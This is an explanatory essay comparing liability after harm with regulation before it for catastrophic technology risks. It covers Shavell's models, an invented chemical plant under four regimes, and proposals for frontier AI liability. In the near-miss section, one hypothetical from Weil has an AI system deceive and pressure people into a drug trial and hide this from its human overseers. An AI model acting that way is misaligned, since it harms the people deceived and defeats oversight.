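# Punishing Harm Afterwards or Regulating Beforehand: Catastrophic Technology Risks and the Case for Pre-Harm Transparency Rules

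## What is the difference between punishing harm and regulating before it?

Governments control dangerous technologies in two broad ways. Ex post enforcement lets people go ahead with an activity and imposes legal consequences, such as damages, fines or prosecution, only if it does harm. Ex ante regulation places duties on people before any harm occurs, such as holding a licence, meeting a safety standard or disclosing how they manage their risks. Most dangerous industries are subject to both. For example, a refinery that passes every inspection can still face a lawsuit after a fire.

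The choice between punishing harm and regulating before it matters most when the possible harm is catastrophic, meaning too large for anyone to compensate or impossible to reverse. A harm can meet one of these conditions without the other. A big oil spill may bankrupt the company that caused it even though the coast eventually recovers, while the loss of a species may be permanent even though it costs no one much money.

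### Timing and content

Arguments about regulation often mix up two things: when officials or courts step in, and what they ask for.

In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, the Harvard legal economist Shavell (2003) distinguishes three moments when the law can intervene. An authority can prevent an act, for example by refusing a nuclear plant permission to operate or by fencing in a reservoir so that nobody can pollute it. It can punish an act whether or not harm follows, as when it fines a hotel for opening without the required sprinklers. Or the courts can wait until harm occurs, as they do under tort law, which lets injured people sue those who injured them. A simple division into "before" and "after" misses cases like the hotel's, where punishment can come after the misconduct but before any harm.

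*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the part of a company's work that they control. Technology-based rules specify the equipment or steps a company must use. Performance-based rules set a required result, such as a ceiling on workers' exposure to a chemical, and let the company choose the method. Management-based rules require the company to find its own hazards, write procedures to control them and check that the procedures work. Coglianese and Lazer think management-based rules suit industries whose plants differ a lot from one another and whose effects on the public are hard for a regulator to measure.

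Disclosure rules do not fit neatly into this scheme. When disclosure is meant to inform the public, Coglianese and Lazer treat it as a goal in its own right, and a regulator might pursue that goal by any of these methods. When it is meant to make managers pay attention to the risks they create, Coglianese and Lazer count it as an elementary form of management-based regulation. A pre-harm transparency rule is an ex ante duty to disclose safety practices, test results or incidents, and it does not itself set a safety standard.

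The timing of a legal rule doesn't determine what it requires or how burdensome it is. After an accident, a court can judge a company by the result alone, examine how it worked, or order it to hand over its files. Before an accident, a regulator can cap emissions, prescribe procedures, or require companies to publish information. A disclosure rule applies early but asks for fairly little, while a damages suit comes late and may end with a jury reviewing the engineers' decisions one by one.

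### The instruments

Seven policy instruments make up most of the options between a lawsuit after an accident and a ban on operating without permission. They are listed here roughly from the latest and least intrusive to the earliest and most intrusive.

| Instrument | Who acts | What triggers it | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The injured person | An injury | The victim: carelessness, injury and the link between them |
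| Strict liability | The injured person | An injury | The victim: injury, its cause, and that the rule covers this activity or product |
| Public suit or prosecution after harm | Government lawyers | Harm, plus a suspected breach of law | The state: whatever the statute lists, beyond reasonable doubt if the charge is criminal |
| Incident reporting | The company | An event that the rule defines | The regulator: the event happened and no timely report came |
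| Disclosure of safety practices | The company | A deadline, or the start of a covered activity | The regulator: the document is missing, incomplete or false |
| Binding standard | An inspector | A breach | The regulator: the breach, with no need for harm |
| Licensing | The company applies and an authority decides | The wish to start or continue | The company: that its operation is safe enough |

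Under negligence law, a defendant is liable only for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), an American plaintiff must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused the plaintiff an injury the law recognises. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the connection is direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could have foreseen the harm. Courts are less willing to hear claims for purely economic losses such as lost revenue. A plaintiff who wins gets compensation, and occasionally punitive damages if the conduct was egregious.

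Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that a court applying negligence must observe the harm and also determine how much care the defendant should have taken and how much it took. A court applying strict liability can skip the questions about care. Negligence is still the dominant rule, though American courts apply strict liability to sellers of defective products and to activities they regard as abnormally dangerous.

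Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage (reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*). Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, accepts the danger requirement but calls the rarity requirement "ill-advised". Under the Restatement's wording, a dangerous technology could stop being subject to strict liability once it came into common use.

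Victims bring both of these suits, which makes sense when they know who hurt them, as they usually do after a car crash. Shavell argues that the state needs its own investigators when finding the culprit takes effort. Government lawyers can then sue or prosecute. Prosecution adds the threat of prison, and criminal law also covers some acts that did no harm, such as a failed murder attempt.

Incident reporting rules require disclosure rather than payment. Legislators have to define what counts as an incident, and the threshold they choose determines what the regulator learns. If they set it at death or injury, the regulator learns about accidents. A lower threshold also covers the near misses and small failures that show how a larger accident could happen.

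Disclosure of safety practices applies earlier still and covers a company's ordinary methods. It differs from a duty to plan. A Massachusetts law described by Coglianese and Lazer requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to draw up plans for using less of them, but the plans stay confidential and companies need not carry them out. A pure transparency rule requires companies to publish their practices without requiring a particular level of safety. Recent AI statutes rely mainly on this kind of rule.

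A binding standard requires a company to take certain steps or achieve certain results. Regulators tend to write standards for things that are easy to judge and check. Shavell points out that fire rules cover sprinklers and exit signs but normally do not limit the amount of wood in a hotel's basement, because an official would struggle to say how much is too much.

Licensing forbids an activity or product until an authority approves it. It also puts the burden of proof on the applicant, who is refused a licence if the evidence is weak. Under every other instrument, the company can carry on unless someone else proves a case against it.

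### One plant under four regimes

Calder Chemical is an invented plant at the edge of a town. It stores a toxic gas in pressurised tanks, and the maintenance crew has twice this year found a relief valve sticking on one of them. Replacing the valve would mean shutting the line for a week. Some months later the tank explodes, and the gas kills six people in the nearest street.

Suppose first that the only law is negligence. Before the explosion, nobody outside the company asks Calder for anything. Its managers decide for themselves whether to replace the valve. A lawyer may warn them that a court could later ask what a reasonable operator would have done, and they have good reason to keep maintenance records. After the explosion, the families sue. The case depends on what the managers knew about the valve, whether other plants would have replaced it, and whether a new one would have prevented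 the explosion. If Calder was reasonably careful, the families get nothing.

Under strict liability, Calder's managers know that good maintenance will be no defence, so they have a reason to ask whether they should store so much gas next to houses at all. After the explosion, nobody has to argue about the valve. The families must show that gas from Calder's tank killed their relatives, and the main legal dispute is over whether storing it counts as abnormally dangerous. The Lewis & Clark text includes a similar problem for law students. A manufacturer in a residential area keeps a toxic by-product in bins, complies with every regulation and takes reasonable care, but must sometimes open the lids, and the wind may then carry fumes to the neighbours. A negligence claim would probably fail on those facts, but a strict liability claim might succeed because it depends on the danger that remains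 despite reasonable care. Even if the families win their case against Calder, the damages may exceed its assets and insurance. The company would then be judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay in full for the harm it caused.

A transparency rule for Calder could be modelled on American practice. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule Overview* describes the plan the agency requires from sites holding more than a set quantity of certain chemicals. The plan contains an evaluation of the worst possible release, a five-year accident history, a prevention programme covering maintenance, monitoring and training, and arrangements for emergencies. Sites must resubmit it every five years. The real rule is also a management standard because it obliges companies to run the programme, but in this example Calder only has to disclose the information in the plan.

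An engineer at Calder therefore spends part of an ordinary week modelling how far the gas would travel, and the town's fire brigade can read the result. The rule doesn't require the managers to replace the valve, but this disclosure may embarrass them into doing so.

The explosion triggers a separate duty to report. *Reporting of Accidental Releases* (2020), a regulation of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), gives the operator eight hours to report a release that causes a death, a serious injury or at least $1 million in property damage. The report includes the name of the chemical, the time of the release, the known numbers of dead and injured, and details of any evacuation. Failing to report is itself unlawful and can bring civil or criminal action. But the rule did not require the operator to report the sticking valve, because it had released nothing and injured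 no one. The CSB therefore first learns of trouble at Calder in the hours after the explosion, when six people have already died.

The American rules on plans are also unsettled. According to the Office of Management and Budget, the EPA added to them in 2017, repealed several major additions in 2019 and issued another rule in 2024. In February 2026 the agency proposed amending the 2024 rule. A note from the law firm Spencer Fane, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), described the changes as substantially deregulatory, with a final rule expected before the end of the year.

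Finally, suppose Calder is in the Australian state of Victoria, which licenses such sites. According to WorkSafe Victoria's *Major hazard facility*, an operator must notify the regulator within 30 days of learning that it stores more than a tenth of the threshold quantity of a listed chemical. If the regulator classes the site as a major hazard, the operator has 90 days to submit an outline for a safety case and up to 30 months to obtain a licence, which lasts at most five years. A safety case is a reasoned argument that the site is under control. WorkSafe Queensland's *Major Hazard Facility operators* describes another Australian state's version, which includes an analysis of every potential major incident and the rationale for each control measure.

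So Calder's managers have to persuade a sceptical regulator, which will usually also visit the site, that the relief valves work. If they fail, they must shut down or cut their stocks below the threshold. After the explosion the families can still sue, but the regulator faces questions too, because it approved the safety case. The Victorian scheme is more lenient than a textbook licence in that it lets an existing site keep running while it prepares its application.

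### Mixed cases

Several common legal tools combine features of both approaches. An injunction, for example, is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A neighbour who sees Calder's tank corroding could ask for one before anything leaks. The neighbour starts the case privately, as in a damages suit, but the court acts before harm, as a regulator would. Shavell gives the example of a firm that neglects a holding pool of toxic waste and could never pay for the damage if the pool failed. This use of injunctions depends on neighbours noticing the danger. They notice smells, noise and vicious dogs, but they are poorly placed to notice a sticking valve inside a locked plant.

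Pre-harm enforcement means penalising a breach of an ex ante duty before anyone has come to harm. The standard example is a hotel fined for having no sprinklers. The fine is for the breach, so its size does not depend on whether harm follows. This makes it ex ante, although people sometimes call it ex post because it is a punishment. Legislators use pre-harm enforcement selectively, partly because of the number of cases it would create. Shavell guesses, in a discussion he calls conjectural, that penalising all dangerous behaviour would produce at least a thousand times as many cases as tort law now handles, since most dangerous behaviour harms nobody.

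Disclosure can also provide evidence for a later lawsuit. Suppose Calder wrote in the plan it filed three years before the explosion that a failed relief valve could send gas over the nearest street. The families' lawyers would use this to show the jury that the company foresaw the danger. Calder's lawyers might use the same plan to show that the company followed careful procedures. The disclosure rule would thus help a court apply a standard of safety, even though the rule itself set none. Managers who expect this have a motive to keep their plans vague.

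Congress has limited this connection in one respect. The statute set out in the CSB's *Legislative Authority* bars any part of the Board's conclusions, findings or recommendations about a release from use in a damages suit. The bar does not cover the company's own filings, so Calder's victims could show a jury the old plan but not the Board's account of why the tank exploded.

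## When does the threat of paying for harm make a firm careful enough?

Under a liability rule, Calder's managers would weigh a week's lost production against the damages they might pay if the valve failed. Whether they replace the valve depends on how much of the harm they expect to pay for. The standard economic treatment of this problem comes from two papers Steven Shavell published in 1984. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* lists four factors that favour either liability or regulation. The second paper puts three of them into a mathematical model, which Shavell had circulated in 1983 as *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*.

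### The four factors

The people who create a risk often know more about it than a regulator does, which favours liability. People who cut down a tree in their own garden know far more than any official about the chance that it will hit the neighbour's garage, and the threat of a lawsuit leaves the decision with them. But sometimes the regulator knows more. Judging whether a chemical causes cancer takes medical and epidemiological expertise that an agency may have and a manufacturer may lack.

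Ability to pay matters because a firm can't lose more than it owns. Hotel fires, dam collapses and explosions can do more damage than the owner's assets would cover.

The chance of a lawsuit matters for a similar reason. A neighbour whose garage is crushed knows whom to sue, but a patient with lung cancer may never learn whether the cause was the workplace, medical X-rays or neither. Some harms take decades to appear, and others are spread so thinly over so many people that no single victim would find a lawsuit worth the trouble.

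Administrative cost, the fourth factor, tends to favour liability, because courts act only after someone is harmed, while inspectors have to check everyone. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, adds that courts should therefore tend to examine conduct in more detail than regulators do. But the cases that do arise are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, litigants' time and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

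Shavell thinks existing law roughly follows these factors, though interest groups also influence it. Ordinary accidents between neighbours or strangers fall mainly under tort law, while hazards to health and the environment are also heavily regulated. He supports this with familiar examples, which make it a plausible reading of the law but don't test the theory.

### The model

Suppose a firm spends an amount *x* on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability *p(x)* of an accident, although each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. An accident does harm *h*, which differs from firm to firm. Society bears both the cost of care and the harm, so the best level of care is the one that minimises

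*x + p(x)h*

At that level, the last dollar of care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar. Firms that could do more harm should spend more.

A firm under strict liability does the same calculation with a smaller sum at stake. Someone sues it with probability *q*, and it cannot pay more than its assets, *y*. It therefore minimises

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

where *min(h, y)* is the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller. If a lawsuit is certain and the assets cover the harm, the two expressions are identical, and the firm takes the right amount of care without any official having to work out what that is. Otherwise it takes too little. And once the harm exceeds the firm's assets, making the harm larger still has no effect on the firm's care.

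A regulator can avoid the problems of assets and lawsuits by making the firm comply before it operates. But in Shavell's model the regulator knows only how harm varies across the industry, not which firm is which, so it sets one standard, *s*, for everybody. It chooses *s* to minimise *s + p(s)E(h)*, where *E(h)* is the average harm, which gives the level of care that would suit an average firm. Safer firms therefore have to spend too much on care, while more dangerous firms are allowed to spend too little.

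Regulation does better than liability in this model if lawsuits are unlikely enough, assets are small enough or firms are similar enough. If none of these holds, liability does better.

### Shavell's example

Shavell gives the example of an industry in which harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, with equal numbers of firms at each $1,000 step. A firm that spends *x* dollars on care has an accident with probability *p(x) = e^(-0.1x)*, so every extra $7 or so halves the probability. The best level of care runs from about $69 for the least dangerous firm to about $92 for the most dangerous. If all firms must meet the same standard, the best one is $86.12, which is the best level of care for a firm that would do $55,000 of harm.

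He compares this standard with liability for three combinations of assets and probability of suit, gives the standards, and says which regime does better. The average costs per firm in the table follow from his formulas and include both care and expected harm. If every firm took the ideal amount of care, the average would be $94.62.

| Assets and chance of suit | Liability alone | Standard of $86.12 alone | Both together | Best standard if both apply |
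|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $94.73 | $96.13 | $94.73 | $70 |
| $70,000 and 65% | $96.17 | $96.13 | $96.04 | $76 |
| $60,000 and 50% | $99.44 | $96.13 | $96.13 | $86.12 |

Liability clearly does better than the standard in the first case and worse in the third. Shavell reports that it also does better in the second, but his own formulas give a near tie, with the standard better by about five cents.

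Shavell stresses that it is generally worth using liability and regulation together. The last column shows that the regulator can usually set a lower standard when liability also applies. In the first case, the fear of damages already makes most firms spend more than $70, so the standard affects only the safest firms, those that would do less than about $13,000 of harm, and $70 is about right for them. In the second case, liability is weaker, and the $76 standard affects firms that would do up to about $31,000 of harm. In the third case, liability alone would not make any firm spend more than about $80. Every firm would cut its spending if the regulator lowered the standard, so the standard stays at $86.12 and liability adds nothing.

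Combining liability with a low standard brings only small gains in this example. In the first case, the gain is about a tenth of a cent per firm, too little to pay for an inspector. The model leaves out administrative costs, so it shows that adding a low standard can improve on liability alone, but not that the improvement is worth the cost of enforcement.

Shavell then supposes that only the regulator knows about part of the harm, perhaps because the science is too technical to pass on. This hidden part is $0, $10,000 or $20,000, and firms know only that each is equally likely. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of suit, the best standard alongside liability is $70 if the hidden part is $10,000 and $81 if it is $20,000. If it is $0, it is best to set no standard, because firms are already more careful than they need to be. So a regulator's better information helps most when firms underestimate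 the danger.

### Harm far beyond the firm's assets

Even the poorest firms in Shavell's example can pay 60% of the worst possible harm, which is why the costs in the table are so close together. Under liability alone, costs are never more than about 5% above the ideal.

A catastrophe changes this because the harm can exceed what the firm is able to pay. The following figures use Shavell's accident function but do not appear in his paper. Under this function, a firm chooses an accident probability equal to 10 divided by the sum it expects to pay after an accident, while the best probability is 10 divided by the harm. Suppose a firm with assets of $50,000 could do $1 million of harm and is certain to be sued. It ought to spend about $115 on care, which would reduce the probability of an accident to 1 in 100,000. It actually spends about $85 and accepts a probability of 1 in 5,000. This saves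 the firm $30 but raises the expected harm from $10 to $200.

The harm is 20 times the firm's assets, and the risk is 20 times what it should be. If the chance of a lawsuit were only one in two, the risk would be 40 times what it should be. The multiple depends on how the probability of an accident falls as the firm spends more on care. If doubling that spending only halved the probability, the firm would still run about 4.5 times the best level of risk and have no financial reason to reduce it.

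A regulator could set the standard of care far from the ideal here and still improve on liability alone. In the million-dollar illustration, any standard between about $85 and $285 would cost society less than liability alone, ignoring the agency's running costs, and the top of that range is more than twice the ideal amount. Shavell's case for a low standard also fails if every firm in the industry is in this position, because no firm would do more than the standard required. The regulator would then have to set the standard as though liability did not exist.

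Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, looks more closely at firms that cannot pay. A firm with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as it would one of $30,000. His example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The utility may spend too little on safety at the plant. It may also build the plant when it should not, because it leaves most of the expected harm out of its calculations.

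Safety standards deal with only the first of these mistakes. A utility that meets every standard still pays nothing for the risk that remains, so it may go ahead with a plant whose benefits don't justify the danger. An authority with the power to refuse a licence could stop it, if it judged the benefits correctly.

A firm also has a stronger reason to be careful under negligence than under strict liability, because proper care removes the chance of having to pay instead of only reducing it. Shavell shows that some firms will therefore take proper care under negligence even though their assets would not cover the harm. With his 1984 accident function and a legal standard that the firm knows, the firm takes proper care as long as the harm is no more than about 2.7 times what it expects to pay. At 20 times, it does not, because the firm in the illustration would have to spend an extra $30 on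 care to avoid an expected bill of $10.

Negligence has its own weakness, because courts judge how carefully a firm acted but rarely ask whether it should have done less of the activity. A careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to consider them when deciding how much to produce. Shavell notes that this problem grows with the expected harm and applies to anything courts would find hard to include in a standard of care, such as research and development.

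Firms in this position also have little reason to buy insurance. If the firm with $30,000 bought cover for $100,000, seven-tenths of its premium would go towards losses it would not otherwise have to pay. Legislators can make insurance compulsory, but if the insurer cannot see how careful the firm is, a fully insured firm may take even less care than an uninsured one.

A rich firm can escape part of the cost too, because no payment fully makes up for a death. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* reaches the same policy conclusion as Shavell for such accidents. When compensation is only partial, a negligence rule alone is inefficient, and the best policy may add a safety standard set below the level of care that courts require.

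### Courts that are unpredictable or wrong

In Shavell's model, firms know exactly what a court will decide if a case gets that far. In practice, a firm facing a negligence rule has to guess what a judge or jury will count as reasonable care. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) studies this uncertainty for a firm that can pay damages in full and whose victims always sue.

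In Kolstad and colleagues' model, a firm minimises the cost of care plus its expected damages, which depend on the probability that the court's standard turns out to be higher than the care the firm took. Uncertainty about that standard encourages the firm to take more care than it should, because a little extra might be just enough to satisfy the court. But it also encourages the firm to take less, because a careless firm might escape liability. Kolstad and colleagues prove that the first effect dominates when the uncertainty is small and the second when it is large.

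With Shavell's numbers, a firm that would do $55,000 of harm should ideally spend about $86 on care. Suppose the firm expects the court's standard to follow a bell curve centred on that figure. It spends about $2 too much if the standard deviation is $4, but about $3 too little if it is $20. The change from too much care to too little comes at a standard deviation of about $8.

Legal standards are uncertain for new technologies. Kolstad and colleagues, in the 1987 working version of their paper, give the example of genetic engineering, where nobody could say what precautions a court would expect after the first accidents. The standards for car accidents are much more certain because courts have decided so many cases.

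A safety standard reduces the firm's uncertainty about how much care a court will require, because the firm can assume that no court will accept less than the regulator does. The firm raises its estimate of what the court will require and takes more care. This helps if the firm would otherwise have taken too little care, but makes matters worse if it was already taking too much. When a standard helps, the best one is again below the ideal level of care, because the firm will do more than the standard requires. Kolstad and colleagues arrive at Shavell's combination of a modest standard and liability without assuming that firms are poor or that victims fail to sue.

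Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) pointed out a gap in the proof in the 1990 article, *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*. They noted that the average damages in cases a firm loses may differ from the average over all cases. They closed the gap with what they call a mild additional premise, so the conclusion holds under slightly narrower conditions.

Court errors can also discourage firms from operating at all. *Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) divides firms into safe ones, for which extra precautions would achieve nothing, and unsafe ones, which should take them. After an accident, a court can see whether the firm took precautions, but it sometimes mistakes a safe firm for an unsafe one.

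As a hypothetical example, suppose precautions cost $1 million, the chance of an accident is 2% at an unsafe plant without them and 1% at a safe plant, and the court misjudges either type a fifth of the time. Damages must then be $62.5 million to make the unsafe plant take precautions. A safe plant that sensibly goes without them faces expected damages of $125,000 because the court might misjudge it. If its owner expects to make less than that before damages, the plant won't open.

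This is a serious loss only if the plant would have been worth more to society than to its owner. Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume that it would, citing energy independence and new medicines as benefits that a company cannot fully charge for. They also assume that the government cannot subsidise the plant. Under these conditions, a regulator can help by classifying plants before they open and limiting the liability of those it finds safe, even if it also makes mistakes.

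Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that a regulator's approval should protect a firm from later lawsuits completely if even an unsafe firm that takes no precautions does more good than harm. If such a firm does more harm than good, approval should only reduce the damages. They think complete protection might suit vaccines but not aircraft. By the same test, it would rarely suit an activity that could cause a catastrophe, unless the catastrophe was very unlikely or the benefits were enormous.

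In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (2013), the published version of their paper, Schwartzstein and Shleifer also object to Shavell's emphasis on firms that cannot pay, noting that regulators often deal with large corporations that have plenty of money and access to insurance. This is a good reason to doubt that inability to pay explains most regulation. It has less force for catastrophes, because Shavell's formula depends on a firm's assets relative to the harm. A company worth $10 billion is no more able to pay for a $200 billion disaster than the small firm in the illustration was to pay for its million-dollar one.

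### Regulators and information

All these models make more favourable assumptions about regulators than about courts or firms. Shavell's regulator lacks information about individual firms, but it knows how care affects risk and wants only to minimise the total cost. Kolstad and colleagues assume that the regulator sets and enforces its standard without error. Schwartzstein and Shleifer allow for honest mistakes but leave out the possibility that officials serve the industry they regulate.

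Liability that looks redundant next to a good regulator is valuable protection against a bad one, provided that firms can pay a reasonable share of the harm. Suppose lobbyists persuaded the regulator in Shavell's example to cut the required spending on care from $86.12 to $40. If this standard were the only control, the average cost per firm would rise from $96 to more than $1,000. If firms also faced liability, with assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, the cut would change nothing, because every firm would already be spending at least $68.

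The models also leave out rules that require information instead of care. In Shavell's model, the firm doesn't share what it knows about its own danger, and the regulator can respond only by choosing a level of care. A disclosure rule could change several quantities in his formulas. A regulator that learned which firms were most dangerous could set different standards for them, and victims who could trace their injuries would be more likely to sue. But the firm with $50,000 would still have only $50,000 to lose, and it would have a reason to understate its risks if it expected an honest account to bring a stricter standard.

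## Why is a first catastrophe the hardest case for liability, and can liability be repaired?

A firm that could not pay for the worst accident it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. This is true of any very large accident, but the first of its kind is a harder case for liability because there is no earlier one to learn from, in court or elsewhere. Lawyers have recently debated this problem mainly in relation to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

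### How the threat of a lawsuit weakens

Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and Hurricane Katrina about $125 billion. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, uses these figures to suggest how much damage a misused or malfunctioning AI system might do. No company could pay $16 trillion, so victims could recover no more than the firm's assets. Courts may award even less. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they think an enormous or open-ended bill would be unfair. Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is much more hopeful about liability, but he too thinks most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for compensation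 to be feasible.

Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that a smaller catastrophe might still leave a country without working courts. In terms of Shavell's model, the probability of a lawsuit falls to zero when the harm is greatest.

In a negligence case, the court must also decide what a careful firm would have done. Judges usually rely on earlier cases, industry custom and safety statutes. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on developers of general-purpose AI. They could not say how courts would decide which injuries a developer should have foreseen, or when it would be liable for a criminal's misuse of its model. Courts were still unsure whether an AI model counts as a product, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). Courts fill such gaps slowly,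 because a case can take years to reach judgment and most good claims settle before then. Until the courts fill them, developers face the kind of wide uncertainty that, in the model by Kolstad and colleagues, leads firms to take too little care.

Deterrence also depends on how likely managers think a disaster is. Suppose ten firms each estimate the chance that a new system will cause a disaster, and their estimates scatter around the truth. The firm with the lowest estimate has the least reason to wait, so it will probably deploy first. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overvalues the prize tends to win the auction. Raising the penalty does little to deter a firm that sees almost no chance of having to pay it.

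Other firms may believe in the danger and go ahead anyway. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to build an AI system that would give the winner nearly everything. A disaster caused by either would ruin both. Each therefore faces the same loss whether it deploys or lets the other deploy, so the size of the disaster, large or small, doesn't affect when it deploys, and the prize still gives it a reason to race. In the model, liability could stop the race if a firm expected to pay for the harm to both rivals, though Tan accepts that nobody could collect after an existential event. The result depends on the loser getting almost nothing, which is not yet true of a market where several developers sell competing models.

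Finally, liability works partly by letting people learn from repeated accidents. After a run of car crashes, engineers find the faulty part, insurers raise some premiums and courts settle what a careful driver does. Each crash harms a few people and makes driving a little safer for everyone else. With a first catastrophe, people learn the lesson only after the harm it might have prevented, and if that harm is irreversible, they may have no later chance to apply it.

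### What a clean record proves

People who have never seen a disaster may take comfort from that, and statisticians use the rule of three to check how much risk could remain. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, the evidence is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a risk of up to about 3/*n* in each trial. This is because a risk of *p* gives a chance of *(1 − p)^n* that all *n* trials pass without incident, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

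After 300 uneventful trials, the risk could still be about 1% per trial, because an operation with that risk would get through all 300 without harm about one time in 20. The true risk may be far lower, but the record alone isn't enough to establish that. If the possible harm is $1 trillion, a 1% risk amounts to $10 billion of expected harm in every trial. It would take about 30,000 uneventful trials to bring the upper limit on the risk down to 0.01%.

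There have not been 300 comparable launches of frontier AI models. After 30 launches without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the risk would be about 10% per launch, and a developer with a true risk of 1% would have a 74% chance of getting through all 30 without one. The rule also assumes that the trials are alike, but developers build each new model to do things the last one could not. A clean record gives no reassurance about extinction, because people can only ever look back on a history in which it did not happen.

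### Charging for near misses

Small accidents should be more common than catastrophes, so they give courts an earlier chance to act. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes that courts use these accidents to penalize developers for risking a catastrophe. If an AI system causes harm that its developer can afford to compensate, but that could easily have been much worse, the developer would pay compensation plus punitive damages for the catastrophic risk. Weil calls such a risk uninsurable, meaning that no court could enforce full compensation if the catastrophe occurred.

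In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and it hides this from the humans in charge. The drug injures 100 people, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm. If the jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. Weil would divide this amount among the victims, adding $20 million in punitive damages to each one's compensation.

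Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for the punitive damages *S* due to one plaintiff:

*S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)*

Here *N* is the uninsurable harm the firm should have expected when it acted, *C_P* is the plaintiff's compensation, and *C_T* is the total compensable harm the firm should have expected. The last fraction measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. *E_P* is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. *E_A* is the average of this measure over all compensable harms.

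Suppose a firm deploys a system with a 1% chance of doing $100 million of harm and a 0.01% chance of doing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 million from the smaller accident (*C_T*) and $100 million from the catastrophe (*N*). The smaller accident happens, and the victims sue together for their $100 million (*C_P*). If *E_P* and *E_A* are equal, the punitive damages are $100 million multiplied by 100, or $10 billion, and the firm pays $10.1 billion including compensation. Before deployment, the firm had a 1% chance of paying this, so its expected liability was $101 million, equal to the expected harm from both accidents.

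This works only if the court uses expected harm for *C_T*. In the same piece, Weil suggests that estimating *C_T* mostly means measuring the harm the system has actually done. In the example, that would make *C_T* $100 million and shrink the punitive damages to $100 million. The firm would then expect to pay $1 million for a risk worth $100 million. The clinical trial example has the same flaw, because $2 billion is the right total only if the firm was certain to face a lawsuit like this one.

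A developer might also work hard to prevent small, embarrassing accidents and do nothing about the large risk. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a danger. His formula offers some protection. If the firm in the example installed a filter that halved the chance of the smaller accident but not of the catastrophe, *C_T* would halve and the punitive award would double to $20 billion, so the firm would gain almost nothing. But a firm that eliminated the small accidents altogether would never pay for the catastrophic risk.

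Somebody also has to estimate *N*. Weil suggests that specialists test a model for each route to catastrophe they can identify. They would estimate the chance that the model could follow the route, and the chance that it would if it could. The total across routes would be a lower bound, since the testers might miss some. If two expert witnesses' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by a factor of ten, so do their estimates of the damages, and the award might be $1 billion or $10 billion.

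Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen the system fail. That advantage is limited because, under his own formula, the jury must judge the risk by what the firm knew or should have known when it acted. Experts can use the failure to decide which dangers to examine, but they cannot raise their estimates of the risk because it happened.

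### Would the award be lawful, and could anyone pay it?

American courts ordinarily award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil thinks most victims of AI could not prove either. State courts or legislatures could remove this requirement, but they could not override the Supreme Court's rulings that the constitutional guarantee of due process limits the size of such awards.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mut. Automobile Ins. Co. v. Campbell* (2003). A Utah couple had won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages from an insurance company, and the Court struck down the punitive award. It said that few awards much above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional, and that the limit might be one to one if the compensation was substantial, as it considered $1 million to be. The worked example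 has a ratio of 100 to 1 and compensation of $100 million.

The table shows what these limits would do to the firm in the example, which creates $101 million of expected harm.

| Punitive damages | Total bill after the smaller accident | Expected bill before deployment | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $1 million | 1% |
| Equal to compensation | $200 million | $2 million | 2% |
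| Nine times compensation | $1 billion | $10 million | 10% |
| Weil's formula | $10.1 billion | $101 million | 100% |

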